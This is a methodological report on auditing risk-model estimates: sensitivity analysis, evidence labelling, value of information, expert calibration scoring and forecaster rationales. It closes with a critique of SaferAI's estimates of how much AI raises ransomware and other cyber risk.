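Varying every input by the same proportion avoids the need to invent ranges. Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty management in complex models*, did this with a Dutch energy model, moving each of its 300 inputs between half and one and a half times its usual value. This shows how strongly the model responds to each input but ignores how uncertain the input is. In the hacking model, varying any one of the four inputs this way would give a result of $5 million to $15 million,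 so the method wouldn't rank them.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues then picked 39 inputs that were either influential or, in one modeller's view, especially uncertain, and asked 19 experts to score the evidence behind them with a pedigree matrix. They plotted strength of evidence against influence on projected carbon dioxide emissions. Three inputs came close to what they call the "danger zone" of high influence and weak evidence: structural change in the economy, population, and the gains in energy efficiency that happen regardless of price. The plot separated inputs better by influence than by evidence, since most average evidence scores fell between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

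Such a plot can be rough, and a sketch is enough for four inputs. PBL describes versions that range from a back-of-the-envelope sketch to a full simulation with group discussion of every input.

### When varying one input at a time misleads

The simple method assumes that each input can change while the others stay the same. If a bigger criminal market also makes each attacker more active, the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker will rise and fall together, and the loss can range from $1 million to $100 million. If more attackers means fewer attempts each, because they compete for the same targets, the loss ranges only from $4 million to $25 million, yet the table of single changes is the same in both cases.

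Attempts can also depend on one another. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that attackers learn from failure, so the 101st phishing attempt is better designed than the first. A model that treats attempts as independent and identical will then understate the chance of an eventual breach.

Some inputs matter only when another input has an unusual value. Suppose the model includes an input for how well the police disrupt any attackers beyond the first 100. With 50 attackers, changing that input does nothing, so the analyst would rank it last, but with 250 it could be one of the most important numbers in the model. Van der Sluijs and colleagues found that the influence of many inputs to the energy model depended on the values of others. They used the Morris method, which also changes one input at a time but starts from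 many different combinations of values for the others.

Sensitivity analysis can't find an influence that the model leaves out. The hacking model defines an attempt as a campaign against one firm, so even with perfect values for all four inputs, it would miss the loss from an attack on a software supplier that shuts down 300 firms at once. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) reports from four case studies that pedigree methods are useful for assessing a model's assumptions as well as its inputs. A team can therefore list the model's structural assumptions alongside its inputs.

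An input without a range causes a similar problem, because its calculated influence will always be zero. The National Academies criticise an EPA analysis of a 2005 clean-air rule for this. The agency simulated the effect of sampling error in the health studies and in the studies used to value the benefits in money, but treated emissions and their movement through the air as exactly known. It acknowledged the omission in the text, but the intervals it labelled 95% were still not true 95% intervals because they left out this uncertainty.

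### Choosing a remedy

If the source is sound but somebody copied it wrongly, as with the 32% in the ransomware estimate that should have been 29%, the team should correct the number and run the model again. But the auditor should check whether the expert adjusted the faulty figure. If Expert C had misread the bank survey and the true rate there was 6%, the estimate wouldn't necessarily rise to 7.5%, because the expert might have seen no need to add a quarter to 6%.

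When the fault lies in the reasoning, the team should show the experts the fault and ask again. For example, an expert who took "44% of attacks stopped" from a headline needs to see the original report, where the 44% were only detected. The team shouldn't show the experts how a new answer would change the total. It should also consider asking someone who never saw the old estimate and so can't anchor on it.

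Widening the range suits a number whose best guess has decent support but whose range covers only part of the uncertainty, such as sampling error. It helps less with a pure guess. Changing the attackers' range from 10–250 to 5–500 may be more honest, but the new ends are as arbitrary as the old ones. The team should also explain why the range grew, or readers may think the team knows less after the audit, when in fact the old range was too narrow.

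If nobody can defend a probability for any value, the team can replace the estimate with scenarios: 10 attackers would cost the industry $2 million a year, 50 would cost $10 million, and 250 would cost $50 million. But readers won't learn how likely each scenario is, and many will assume that the middle one is the forecast. The National Academies raise this objection to an EPA study of fine particles in the air, which calculated a separate risk from each expert's judgement without weighting or combining the results, but they concede that seeing the spread may still be enlightening.

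A team can also withhold the total and publish only the part with better support. This makes sense when one assumption dominates the total and plausible values of that assumption would lead to opposite decisions. Without the number of attackers, the other three inputs give a loss of about $200,000 a year per attacker, with an 80% range of roughly $65,000 to $590,000. A reader who has a count of attackers can multiply it by the loss per attacker to get the total.

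A comparison may also remain valid when an estimate behind it is unsupported. Suppose one programme would cut the success rate from 5% to 4%, and another at the same price would cut the loss per successful attempt by 30%. The second is better whether there are ten attackers or 250. This works only because both options depend on the same unknown, the number of attackers. When two risks have separate unknowns, comparing them is harder than estimating either. The National Academies describe two independent risks that each have a median of 10 and a 90% range whose top is 37 times its bottom. The ratio between them has a 90% range from 0.078 to 12.9, a factor of 165, so it would be wrong to report that the risks are equal.

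Deleting an unsupported input implicitly gives it another value, so it doesn't solve the problem, even if it looks cautious. Removing a factor from a multiplication sets it to one. Without the success rate, the hacking model counts every attempt as a success, and the yearly loss becomes $200 million. Without the number of attackers, it gives the loss from a single attacker. In a model that adds up costs, deleting a cost sets it to zero, even though zero is usually the one value known to be wrong.

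### When a measurement is worth paying for

The remaining remedy is to measure the quantity. Whether this is worth the money depends on how the result would change someone's decisions. Economists call the expected gain from better decisions the value of information.

Suppose a shared defence programme would cost the industry $8 million a year and halve its losses. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the other three inputs are exactly right and that the number of attackers has only three possible values.

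| Attackers | Chance | Yearly loss | Saving from programme | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | $2 million | $1 million | −$7 million |
| 50 | 50% | $10 million | $5 million | −$3 million |
| 250 | 25% | $50 million | $25 million | +$17 million |

Buying the programme gains an average of 0.25 × (−7) + 0.5 × (−3) + 0.25 × 17 = $1 million a year, although someone who looked only at the best guess of 50 attackers would reject it. If the industry could count the attackers first, it would buy the programme only if there were 250, for an average gain of 0.25 × 17 = $4.25 million a year. A perfect count is therefore worth $3.25 million a year. A real count would contain errors and be worth somewhat less.

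The industry should buy the programme at $500,000 even if there are only ten attackers, and refuse it at $30 million even if there are 250. Counting the attackers would not change either decision, even though their number is still uncertain. Lowell's *At What Level Will Decision-Makers Be Able to Use Uncertainty Information?* makes the same point with a fictitious Australian catchment where a model predicts that salt will ruin 100 hectares. If that loss would be trivial, or an irreversible catastrophe, uncertainty about the prediction may not affect policy. Better information helps most when the predicted loss is between those extremes.

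The 25% and 50% in the table are assumptions too, so the team should try other values. If the chance of 250 attackers were 10% and the chance of 50 were 65%, the industry would do better to reject the programme, but a perfect count would still be worth $1.7 million a year. Delay can also cause harm, as the National Academies warn, because people may remain exposed to a hazard while analysts refine their work.

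Measurement can't remove every uncertainty either. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge, which further study can reduce, from uncertainty caused by natural variation, which it can't. If all four best guesses in the hacking model were exactly right, the expected number of successful attacks across the industry would be 50 a year, but chance alone could easily make the actual number 36 or 64.

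### A table to publish with the model

Readers of the model need to see each estimate's label, its influence and the decision made about it in one table. For the hacking model, that table might look like this.

| Number | Label | Source | Share of variance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attackers (10 to 250) | Best guess and range: assumption | None | 68% | Show results for 10, 50 and 250. Price a count. |
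| 20 attempts each (10 to 40) | Best guess and top: extrapolation. Bottom: assumption | Seized records of attacks on hospitals, halved | 13% | Ask the expert again about the halving and the bottom of the range. |
| 5% succeed (3% to 8%) | Best guess: research. Bottom: extrapolation. Top: assumption | Industry survey, 40 of 800 | 6% | Keep. |
| $200,000 per success ($100,000 to $400,000) | Best guess: research. Range: assumption | Last year's reports to the regulator | 13% | Replace the range with one based on earlier years' reports. |

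The last action is the easiest, because the regulator probably has several years of reports that would show how much the average loss varies. The top of the success rate's range is also an assumption, but the team can address it later because the success rate accounts for only 6% of the variance. The team should date the table and recalculate each input's share of the variance after every change, because narrowing one range increases the shares of all the others.

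### When not to report a single probability

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The middle column follows a summary by Touzet and colleagues.

| Level | What the analyst provides | In the hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | Hackers can cost these firms money |
| 1 | The worst case | Every firm in the industry has to close |
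| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $320 million, with all four inputs at the top of their ranges |
| 3 | A best estimate | $10 million |
| 4 | One curve, with the probability of exceeding each size of loss | A 14% chance of losing more than $50 million |
| 5 | Several curves, which show how far the probabilities depend on gaps in knowledge | A separate curve for each number of attackers |

Even level 3 needs care. With the lognormal ranges used above, the median loss is about $10 million, but a small chance of very large losses raises the mean to about $31 million. The National Academies say that terms like "best estimate" have little value unless the analyst defines them.

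The 14% at level 4 is correct given the ranges, but it hides a great deal. If there are ten attackers, the chance of losing more than $50 million is below 0.01%. With 50 attackers it is about 3%, and with 250 it is about 49%. The 14% is a blend of these, in proportions set by a range that an expert made up. (A full level 5 analysis would also separate chance variation from the uncertainty in the other three inputs, which these curves combine.)

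A single probability is reasonable if all the curves lead to the same decision, or if measurements support the weights used to blend them. It shouldn't be reported when the curves lead to different decisions and the weights are assumed. If a regulator tolerates at most a 5% chance of losing $50 million, the industry fails with an estimate of 14%, but it would pass if the estimate assumed 50 attackers and fail by a wide margin if it assumed 250. Abrahamsson calls comparisons with a fixed target fairly arbitrary when the analysis doesn't describe its uncertainties.

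The team could instead report that the chance is between almost zero and 49%, depending on the number of attackers. This is a simple case of probability-bound analysis, which uses an interval for the input that nobody can put probabilities on and ordinary probabilities for the other inputs. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) list it as one of several alternatives to a single distribution.

Touzet and colleagues want analysts to aim for the higher levels when the stakes are high. But higher levels need more inputs, and for some quantities those inputs don't exist. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, use "ignorance" for cases where people don't know the possible outcomes or mechanisms, so neither a probability distribution nor a plausible range means much. If the industry had never seen an attack through a shared supplier and had no idea how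 one might spread, five smooth curves would hide that ignorance. An honest report would give only a description of the hazard (level 0) and a worst case (level 1).

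## Whether well-supported estimates are more accurate

An evidence audit doesn't compare estimates with true values, so it can't confirm that better-supported estimates are more likely to be right. The remedies for unsupported estimates all depend on that assumption, which seems reasonable because a survey of 800 attempts should be more accurate than a guess.

### Knowledge that experts can't cite

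The investigator's 5% success rate counts as an assumption because it comes from her memory of 20 years of casework. A consultant who has never handled a break-in could take 4% from a survey of banks, argue that this industry has weaker defences, and have the resulting estimate labelled an extrapolation. Many people would still trust the investigator more.

The labels could even make a model worse. A team that wants a clean audit may choose experts for how often they cite research rather than how well they know the subject, and an expert who wants a good label may replace a sound hunch with a less accurate published figure. Readers who see a citation may also stop asking whether the number is accurate.

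Written reasons also don't reliably show how someone reached a number. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* that forecasters leave out reasoning that is hard to put into words, and may add justifications afterwards that played no part in the forecast.

These objections limit what a label can mean, but it is still useful. The investigator's label shows that readers can't check her 5%. The team has to test separately whether her judgement is good. Readers will probably treat the labels as a ranking regardless of the notes, so a team with evidence of an expert's accuracy should print it beside the label.

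### Scoring experts on seed questions

Cooke's Classical Model tests experts with seed questions. For each question, the expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, and over many questions the true values should fall into the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, measures how well the results fit those proportions. If *M* is the number of seed questions and *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares of true values in each band, the analyst first calculates

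*r* = 2*M* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)]

The statistic *r* is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an *r* at least as large as the one observed by chance. The analyst calculates this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

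The information score measures how much the expert narrows down the answer, compared with spreading the probability evenly over all possible values. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives examples for a percentage between 0 and 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it. The table shows an invented panel with ten seed questions and no minimum score. The patterns of hits and misses come from Hanea and Nane.

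| Expert | True values in each band, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Q | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 49% |
| R | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.20 | 0.002 | Under 1% |

For Expert R,

*r* = 20 × (0.6 × ln 6 − 0.4 × ln 2.25) ≈ 15

R gave narrow ranges and missed the truth six times out of ten. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly about twice in a thousand tries. (Hanea and Nane describe this calibration score as of order 10⁻², but their formula gives 0.002.) The narrow ranges earned R a high information score, but that hardly helps when calibration is so poor. Citing a source for every answer would not have changed R's score, because the method scores only the numbers.

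The difference between P and Q means much less than it seems to. In Hanea and Nane's example, the expert who scored 0.39 gave the same 90% ranges as the one who scored 0.83. They differed only in four medians, where the lower-scoring expert's matched the true values exactly. The formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the band below it, so these four perfect guesses lowered the score. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good calibration and ignoring fine differences. Of 322 experts in older studies held by Delft University of Technology, 73% scored below 0.05.

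### The dispute over performance weights

Hanea and Nane compared performance weights with equal weights in 63 studies that had at least ten seed questions. The performance-weighted combination was clearly better calibrated in 32 studies, the equally weighted combination was clearly better calibrated in 5, and there was no clear difference in the other 26. Performance weights also gave more informative answers in the vast majority of studies.

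However, these results come from the same seed questions that set the weights, so they may overstate the advantage of performance weights. Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing the combination on the rest. Hanea and Nane say that published cross-validation tests confirm the advantage. But *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) devotes a section to discrepancies between past cross-validation studies, so the results have not been uniform.

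There are few seed questions to divide between setting the weights and testing the result. If Expert R had missed in the same proportions on only five questions, the calibration score would be about 0.06 instead of 0.002, and R's share of the weight would rise from under 1% to about 5%. Setting the weights with half the questions therefore makes it harder to tell good experts from bad ones, but using more leaves fewer to test the result. Two analysts who split the same data differently may reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

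Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some researchers reject the method altogether. They also accept that equal weights often do well when the analyst needs only a central estimate, but claim that performance weights are better for quantifying uncertainty. Nobody seems to have shown that the difference in scores leads to different decisions. Performance weights look like a reasonable choice for a team that needs good ranges and has enough relevant seed questions. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 questions of interest.

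### When seed questions don't resemble the real question

The weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the questions of interest. The best seed questions call for a prediction in the same field that can be checked soon after the elicitation. For example, experts estimating the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030 might also estimate the share for 2015 to 2018, a month before the official report on those years appears. Even then, a good score shows that they can judge the recent past, but the question of interest is about a decade ahead.

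Seed questions are often a worse match for the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane describe an elicitation about a parasite in an oyster species for which no data existed. The seed questions therefore had to cover the same parasite in a different oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects.

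Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not at predicting another kind of slow political change. Skill at one of these tasks would therefore have been a poor reason to give someone's forecasts extra weight on the other.

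Some mismatch between the seed questions and the model's questions is almost unavoidable. Seed questions must be about quantities somebody has measured, but a model depends most on experts for quantities nobody has. In the hacking model, the team could write seed questions about losses, using the regulator's unpublished reports, but not about the number of attackers. An expert who knows what break-ins cost may not know how many attackers there are. A good seed score is therefore evidence about the expert, but only indirect evidence about any particular assumption.

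### Forecasters' rationales and their accuracy

Forecasting tournaments provide thousands of estimates with written reasons and known outcomes, which most risk models lack. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to detect whether a forecaster had compared the question with similar past cases. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile, one forecaster wrote about what its leader does when he feels ignored. Another noted when the last such launch had happened, which is the kind of reasoning the software looked for.

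Among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament, use of past cases correlated with accuracy at 0.18. In four years of an earlier tournament, with 69,263 forecasts, the correlation was 0.32. Both correlations were modest, but significantly higher than the correlation between accuracy and rationale length.

Evidence on citing sources is less consistent. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found that better forecasters quoted more from outside sources. The 2022 study found the same in the earlier tournament, where better forecasters also posted more web links. In the 2019 tournament, neither quotations nor links were significant signs of accuracy. Better forecasters may cite more simply because they work harder, in which case making a careless forecaster add links would do little to improve accuracy.

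An experiment within the earlier tournament suggests that judging forecasters on their written rationales improves accuracy only slightly. The organisers told some forecasters they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, which included looking for past cases. This added about 21 words to the average rationale but improved accuracy by only 0.04 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team. In that year's raw averages, trained teams judged on their rationales scored 0.18, slightly below the 0.21 of other trained teams.

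The same tournament gives a reason not to let experts label their own estimates. Forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had used past cases, but their answers had a correlation of only 0.29 with what the software found in their rationales. Although the software could be wrong about some rationales, its findings predicted accuracy more than twice as well as the forecasters' own answers (0.33 against 0.15).

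Karvetski and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 55,463 forecast rationales on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as oversimplifying or using statistics. They combined the scores into one measure of quality. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts (about 4% of the variation) and 0.51 for a forecaster's average over a season, where good and bad luck partly cancel out. The measure was much better at identifying poor forecasts than at separating good ones from excellent ones. An auditor could reasonably treat a weak rationale as a warning, but could not rely on a strong one to show that an estimate is accurate.

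Where a forecaster has a track record, it is a better guide to accuracy than the quality of their rationales. When the researchers used one season to predict the next, past accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with later accuracy, compared with 0.55 for rationale quality.

The study also supports the worry that citations can make a poor estimate look good. Other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 rationales, and their ratings correlated at just 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts. The raters strongly preferred long rationales (0.62) and factual ones (0.64). Length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and facts did little to predict it once the analysis allowed for the other patterns. Extreme confidence was the clearest sign of a bad forecast, but the raters hardly penalised it.

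This comparison is a little unfair to the raters, who saw only the text, while the language model also saw the forecast and could check whether the two matched. In a second set of 42,809 rationales, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the model's scores did (0.19 against 0.16). Those raters also favoured longer rationales.

None of these tests shows whether estimates based on research are more accurate than those based on extrapolation or assumption, because the researchers scored the text of the rationales and didn't trace the sources. One of the 60 patterns was whether the forecaster had assessed a source's reliability, but they dropped it because it appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. A direct test would label the numbers behind a set of forecasts as research, extrapolation or assumption before the outcomes are known. If the labels predicted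 accuracy with a correlation of 0.19, the study would need about 215 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

The effect of an evidence dossier is also hard to isolate. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 forecasters and 199 events, lists working in teams that shared information and discussed rationales among the main predictors of accuracy. But teams do much more than share documents. A cleaner test would be to give the dossier to a random half of the experts and compare the two halves' accuracy on seed questions whose answers the dossier doesn't contain.

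### Why agreement isn't evidence

Experts may agree little even when they all have the same evidence, which is a problem if their agreement is used as a substitute for an unknown true value. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026) found little agreement among seven experts asked about a plan to move the sihek, a kingfisher that survives only in captivity, to a remote Pacific atoll. The experts judged how likely the sihek were to arrive infected with each of seven pathogens, and what would happen to the birds and to other wildlife if they were infected.

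One specialist had summarised the evidence on each pathogen, and all seven experts received the summaries. They then answered in the IDEA protocol's two rounds. To measure disagreement, Ewen and colleagues divided the difference between each pair of best guesses by the pair's average, then averaged the results over all the pairs. For example, guesses of 10% and 30% differ by 20 points and average 20%, so their disagreement is 100%.

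By this measure, average disagreement ranged from 94% for one pathogen to 151% for another. When two experts disagree by 151%, one estimate is about seven times the other, such as 36% and 5%. The measure exaggerates differences between small probabilities. If the experts who guessed 10% and 30% had instead estimated the chance that a bird was healthy, they would have said 90% and 70%, and their disagreement would be only 25%.

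After discussion, disagreement among the experts rose for nine of the 20 quantities they estimated, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. The largest rise was for deaths from West Nile virus, from 69% to 120%. Ewen and colleagues think that the experts held different views of how the diseases work, and that unclear wording was not the main problem. The experts' lack of formal training beforehand may also have contributed.

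The rise in disagreement doesn't show that the discussion failed, because an expert who hears a good argument may move away from the group and closer to the truth. In the earlier starfish example, the experts' average did move towards the truth after discussion, but we know this only because somebody had counted the starfish on the reef. Nobody had data on released sihek to compare with the estimates. Without such data, Ewen and colleagues were unsure what they could use to score the seven experts, so they gave them equal weight.

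Close agreement among the seven experts would not have shown that their estimates were accurate either, because all seven had read the same summaries. Ewen and colleagues note that estimates with no noise can still contain error.

Even so, a team that consulted only one of the seven would not have known that another might give a figure several times higher. The managers decided to go ahead with the move despite the uncertainty. Records of which birds fall ill could eventually show whose estimates were closest.

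## Auditing estimates of how much AI adds to cyber and biological risk

To estimate how much AI adds to a risk, an analyst needs a baseline (the risk without AI) and an uplift (the increase attributed to AI). Both are hard to observe, because attackers don't publish their failures and nobody can observe the same year both with and without AI. SaferAI's nine models of cyber risk, the source of the ransomware estimates traced earlier, contain estimates of both. In biology, an auditor can also compare the experts' estimates with the results of a randomized trial.

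### How SaferAI's models work

The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs. In each, Murray and colleagues multiply four kinds of factor: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Their published example concerns criminal groups that use ransomware against small and medium-sized firms:

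yearly harm = 10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

To get the 6.4%, the team divides an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each step given success at the one before, and multiplies these chances, because an attack fails if any step fails.

The team took its baseline figures from the cybersecurity press, government agencies, police and security vendors. One specialist then reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted any changes. The team concedes that reviewers who start from a finished model may stay close to its numbers. The published example doesn't mark which numbers a reviewer changed, so the reason printed for a number may have been written for an earlier figure.

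To estimate the uplift, the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems. Experts looked at a task and estimated what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and every easier one. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario had ten factors with five tasks each, so each expert gave 50 estimates per round, for a total of 450. They gave ranges and reasons with their estimates, then revised them after a discussion under the IDEA protocol. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by instructing a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists.

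### Labels for the baseline

The table covers all 16 best guesses in the ransomware baseline. SaferAI doesn't use basis labels, so the ones here come from applying the three labelling questions to its published reasons. Another auditor might change one or two of them.

| Number | Best guess | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | Assumption | The chain of calculations traced earlier includes several assumed numbers. |
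| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Assumption | The team chose it from three rough calculations. |
| Two preparatory steps | 100% each | Assumption | An attempt counts only once a group has found a vulnerable firm, so these steps succeed by definition. |
| Getting into the network | 60% | Assumption | The team found no published success rates. |
| Running malicious code | 50% | Assumption | The earlier trace found no calculation behind it. |
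| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | Assumption | The team mentions a lack of good statistics. |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | Assumption | The team selected it after listing several figures on defences. |
| Collecting files | 90% | Assumption | A survey found that 17% of small businesses encrypt their data, which would suggest 83%. |
| Three other middle steps | 85%, 90%, 85% | Assumption | The team cites no success rates. |
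| Locking the victim's data | 80% | Assumption | The team wrote that the figure "should be quite high". |
| Victim pays | 30% | Extrapolation | About 30% of negotiations end in payment, but some victims may never negotiate. |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | Extrapolation | The team scaled up a survey's average payment. |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | Research | A survey found $638,000 for firms with 100 to 250 employees. |

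Thirteen of the 16 numbers are assumptions, two are extrapolations and one comes from research. The research figure is for recovery, which matters a good deal because it makes up about 80% of the damage per attack. But the figure comes from a vendor's survey that asked firms about their most significant attack, so the average for all attacks is probably lower.

Most of the assumptions come with long lists of citations, and two of them are close to being extrapolations. For locking the victim's data, the team cites one report that 57% of attempts to compromise backups succeed and another that 58% of backups fail during recovery. If those two events are independent, the chance that a victim is left without a working backup is

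1 − (0.43 × 0.42) ≈ 82%

This is very close to the team's 80%, but the team doesn't give the calculation. For spreading through the network, it cites a survey in which 34% of firms kept a backup physically separate from the internet. The remaining 66% is almost the same as its estimate of 65%. Either match could be a coincidence, so the team would need to confirm the reasoning before an auditor changed the labels.

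### The 200 attempts a year

The estimate of 200 attempts has the most serious problem in the sample. The team chose it from three figures. The first, 150, comes from assumptions about how many days an attack takes and how many of a group's ten members work on attacks. The third, 400, comes from the assumption that the group needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated.

The second figure, 350, is the only one that uses records of past attacks. The team took three to four successful attacks per person per year, divided by a success rate of about 10% to get 35 attempts, and multiplied by ten people. But the 10% differs from the model's own 6.4%. Several of the records also count attacks per affiliate, and the team elsewhere defines an affiliate as the whole group. If a whole group has three or four successes a year, a 10% success rate gives about 35 attempts, a tenth of the team's number.

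In the model, each group makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds in 6.4% of them, or about 13. The team's own sources suggest three to six successes per affiliate, which would lower the estimated yearly harm from $102 million to between about $24 million and $49 million. The true figure may lie in between, because many affiliates are only one or two people and a group of ten should manage more attacks. The bottom of the team's range, 75 attempts, would give about five successes, so the range includes values that fit the sources, but the best guess of 200 is probably too high.

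### Where a benchmark score stops being evidence

Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. A score on either measures an AI's performance on test tasks. To estimate a criminal's chance of success from that score, an expert has to infer that the tasks resemble the attack, that criminals can get the same help from the AI, and that defenders don't adapt. The team assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, and leaves new defences out of its models.

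Even the first step, turning a score into a level of ability, involves more judgement than it seems. BountyBench doesn't rank its 47 tasks by difficulty, so the team ranked them with help from a language model. The best AI system on record had solved five, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. The team added these ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and concluded that the system could solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

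For Cybench, the team instead took the share of tasks the system solved and counted that far up from the easiest. Applying the same rule to BountyBench would put the system at about the 5th task, and the nearest task any expert considered would be the 3rd. The experts' estimates for "current" AI would then have come from a much easier task.

The human experts' version also contains an inconsistency. The team matched current AI to a task ranked 13th in the text but 16th in a table. The 13th task on the team's list is a different flaw in the same software. If the table is right, the task was too hard for a system placed at 14th, and the human estimates of current uplift are too high by the team's own rule.

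The next inference depends on what the attacker is doing. Finding a flaw in real software is similar to one part of breaking into a network, so BountyBench is relevant there. Persuading a victim to pay is a different skill. The team used Cybench for that factor because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, and better encryption might strengthen the criminals' position. The team admits that neither benchmark is ideal, and several human experts also found it hard to generalize from the benchmark to this step. The team also notes that the size of the ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

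The clearest case is the scenario in which an amateur sends fraudulent emails, which has the largest estimated uplift from current AI of all nine. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalized emails and gather information about the people targeted, but neither benchmark tests these skills. Their reasons may be sound, but they would have been the same whatever the AI had scored, so the estimate doesn't come from the score.

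### Labels for the uplift

The paper's tables don't include the human experts' individual estimates, so this audit uses the 20 values from the simulated experts for the same ransomware scenario. They cover ten factors, each estimated for the best AI available in October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Each label applies to the claim that AI changes the factor at all.

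| Factor | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task | Benchmark | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% | BountyBench | Extrapolation |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% | BountyBench | Extrapolation |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% | BountyBench | Extrapolation |
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 | BountyBench | Extrapolation |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 | BountyBench | Extrapolation |
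| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% | Cybench | Assumption |
| Locking the victim's data | 80% | 82% | 84% | Cybench | Assumption |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% | Cybench | Assumption |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 | Cybench | Assumption |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 | Cybench | Assumption |

The first three factors involve technical work close to what BountyBench tests. The estimates for the number of groups and attempts rely on a disputed extrapolation that AI reduces the skill and time an attack requires. Some of the human experts argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is being accepted, citing one gang that demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. They also argued that more attacks would bring more risk of being caught.

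The simulated experts' reasons undermine the link for the Cybench factors. They repeatedly noted that solving puzzles has little in common with running a victim's computer systems, and that what the victim pays depends largely on its finances, backups and policies.

The size of every change in the table is an assumption. No source shows that an AI with a given score raises the chance of getting in by six points rather than two or 20. Some of the smaller changes may not reflect the experts' judgement. The team didn't ask about AI's effect on steps where the baseline was already at least 85%, but the published values for those steps still changed. One fell from 85% to 81% and another rose from 85% to 91%, presumably because of how the team fitted curves to the estimates. The estimated effects of current AI on the other steps are between two and 11 points, so a reader shouldn't read much into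 a five-point change.

The uplift also depends on the baseline in a way the table doesn't show. The simulated experts often argued that AI could add little to a step because its baseline was already high. But those baselines are assumptions, so the experts were using one unmeasured number to justify another. If AI made the five technical steps in the table certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise about ninefold from the baseline best guesses. It could rise more than 250-fold from the bottom of the team's ranges, but less than twofold from the top.

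### How human and simulated experts differ

For the ransomware scenario, the team had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups differed much more, and were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated ones.

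This makes it hard to trust the simulated experts on the other eight scenarios, which have no human estimates for comparison. The agreement on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a baseline of 70% leaves little room to disagree about an increase. The comparison for current AI is inexact because the human estimates were based on the 11th Cybench task and the simulated ones on the 19th, as the team had given the human experts fewer tasks.

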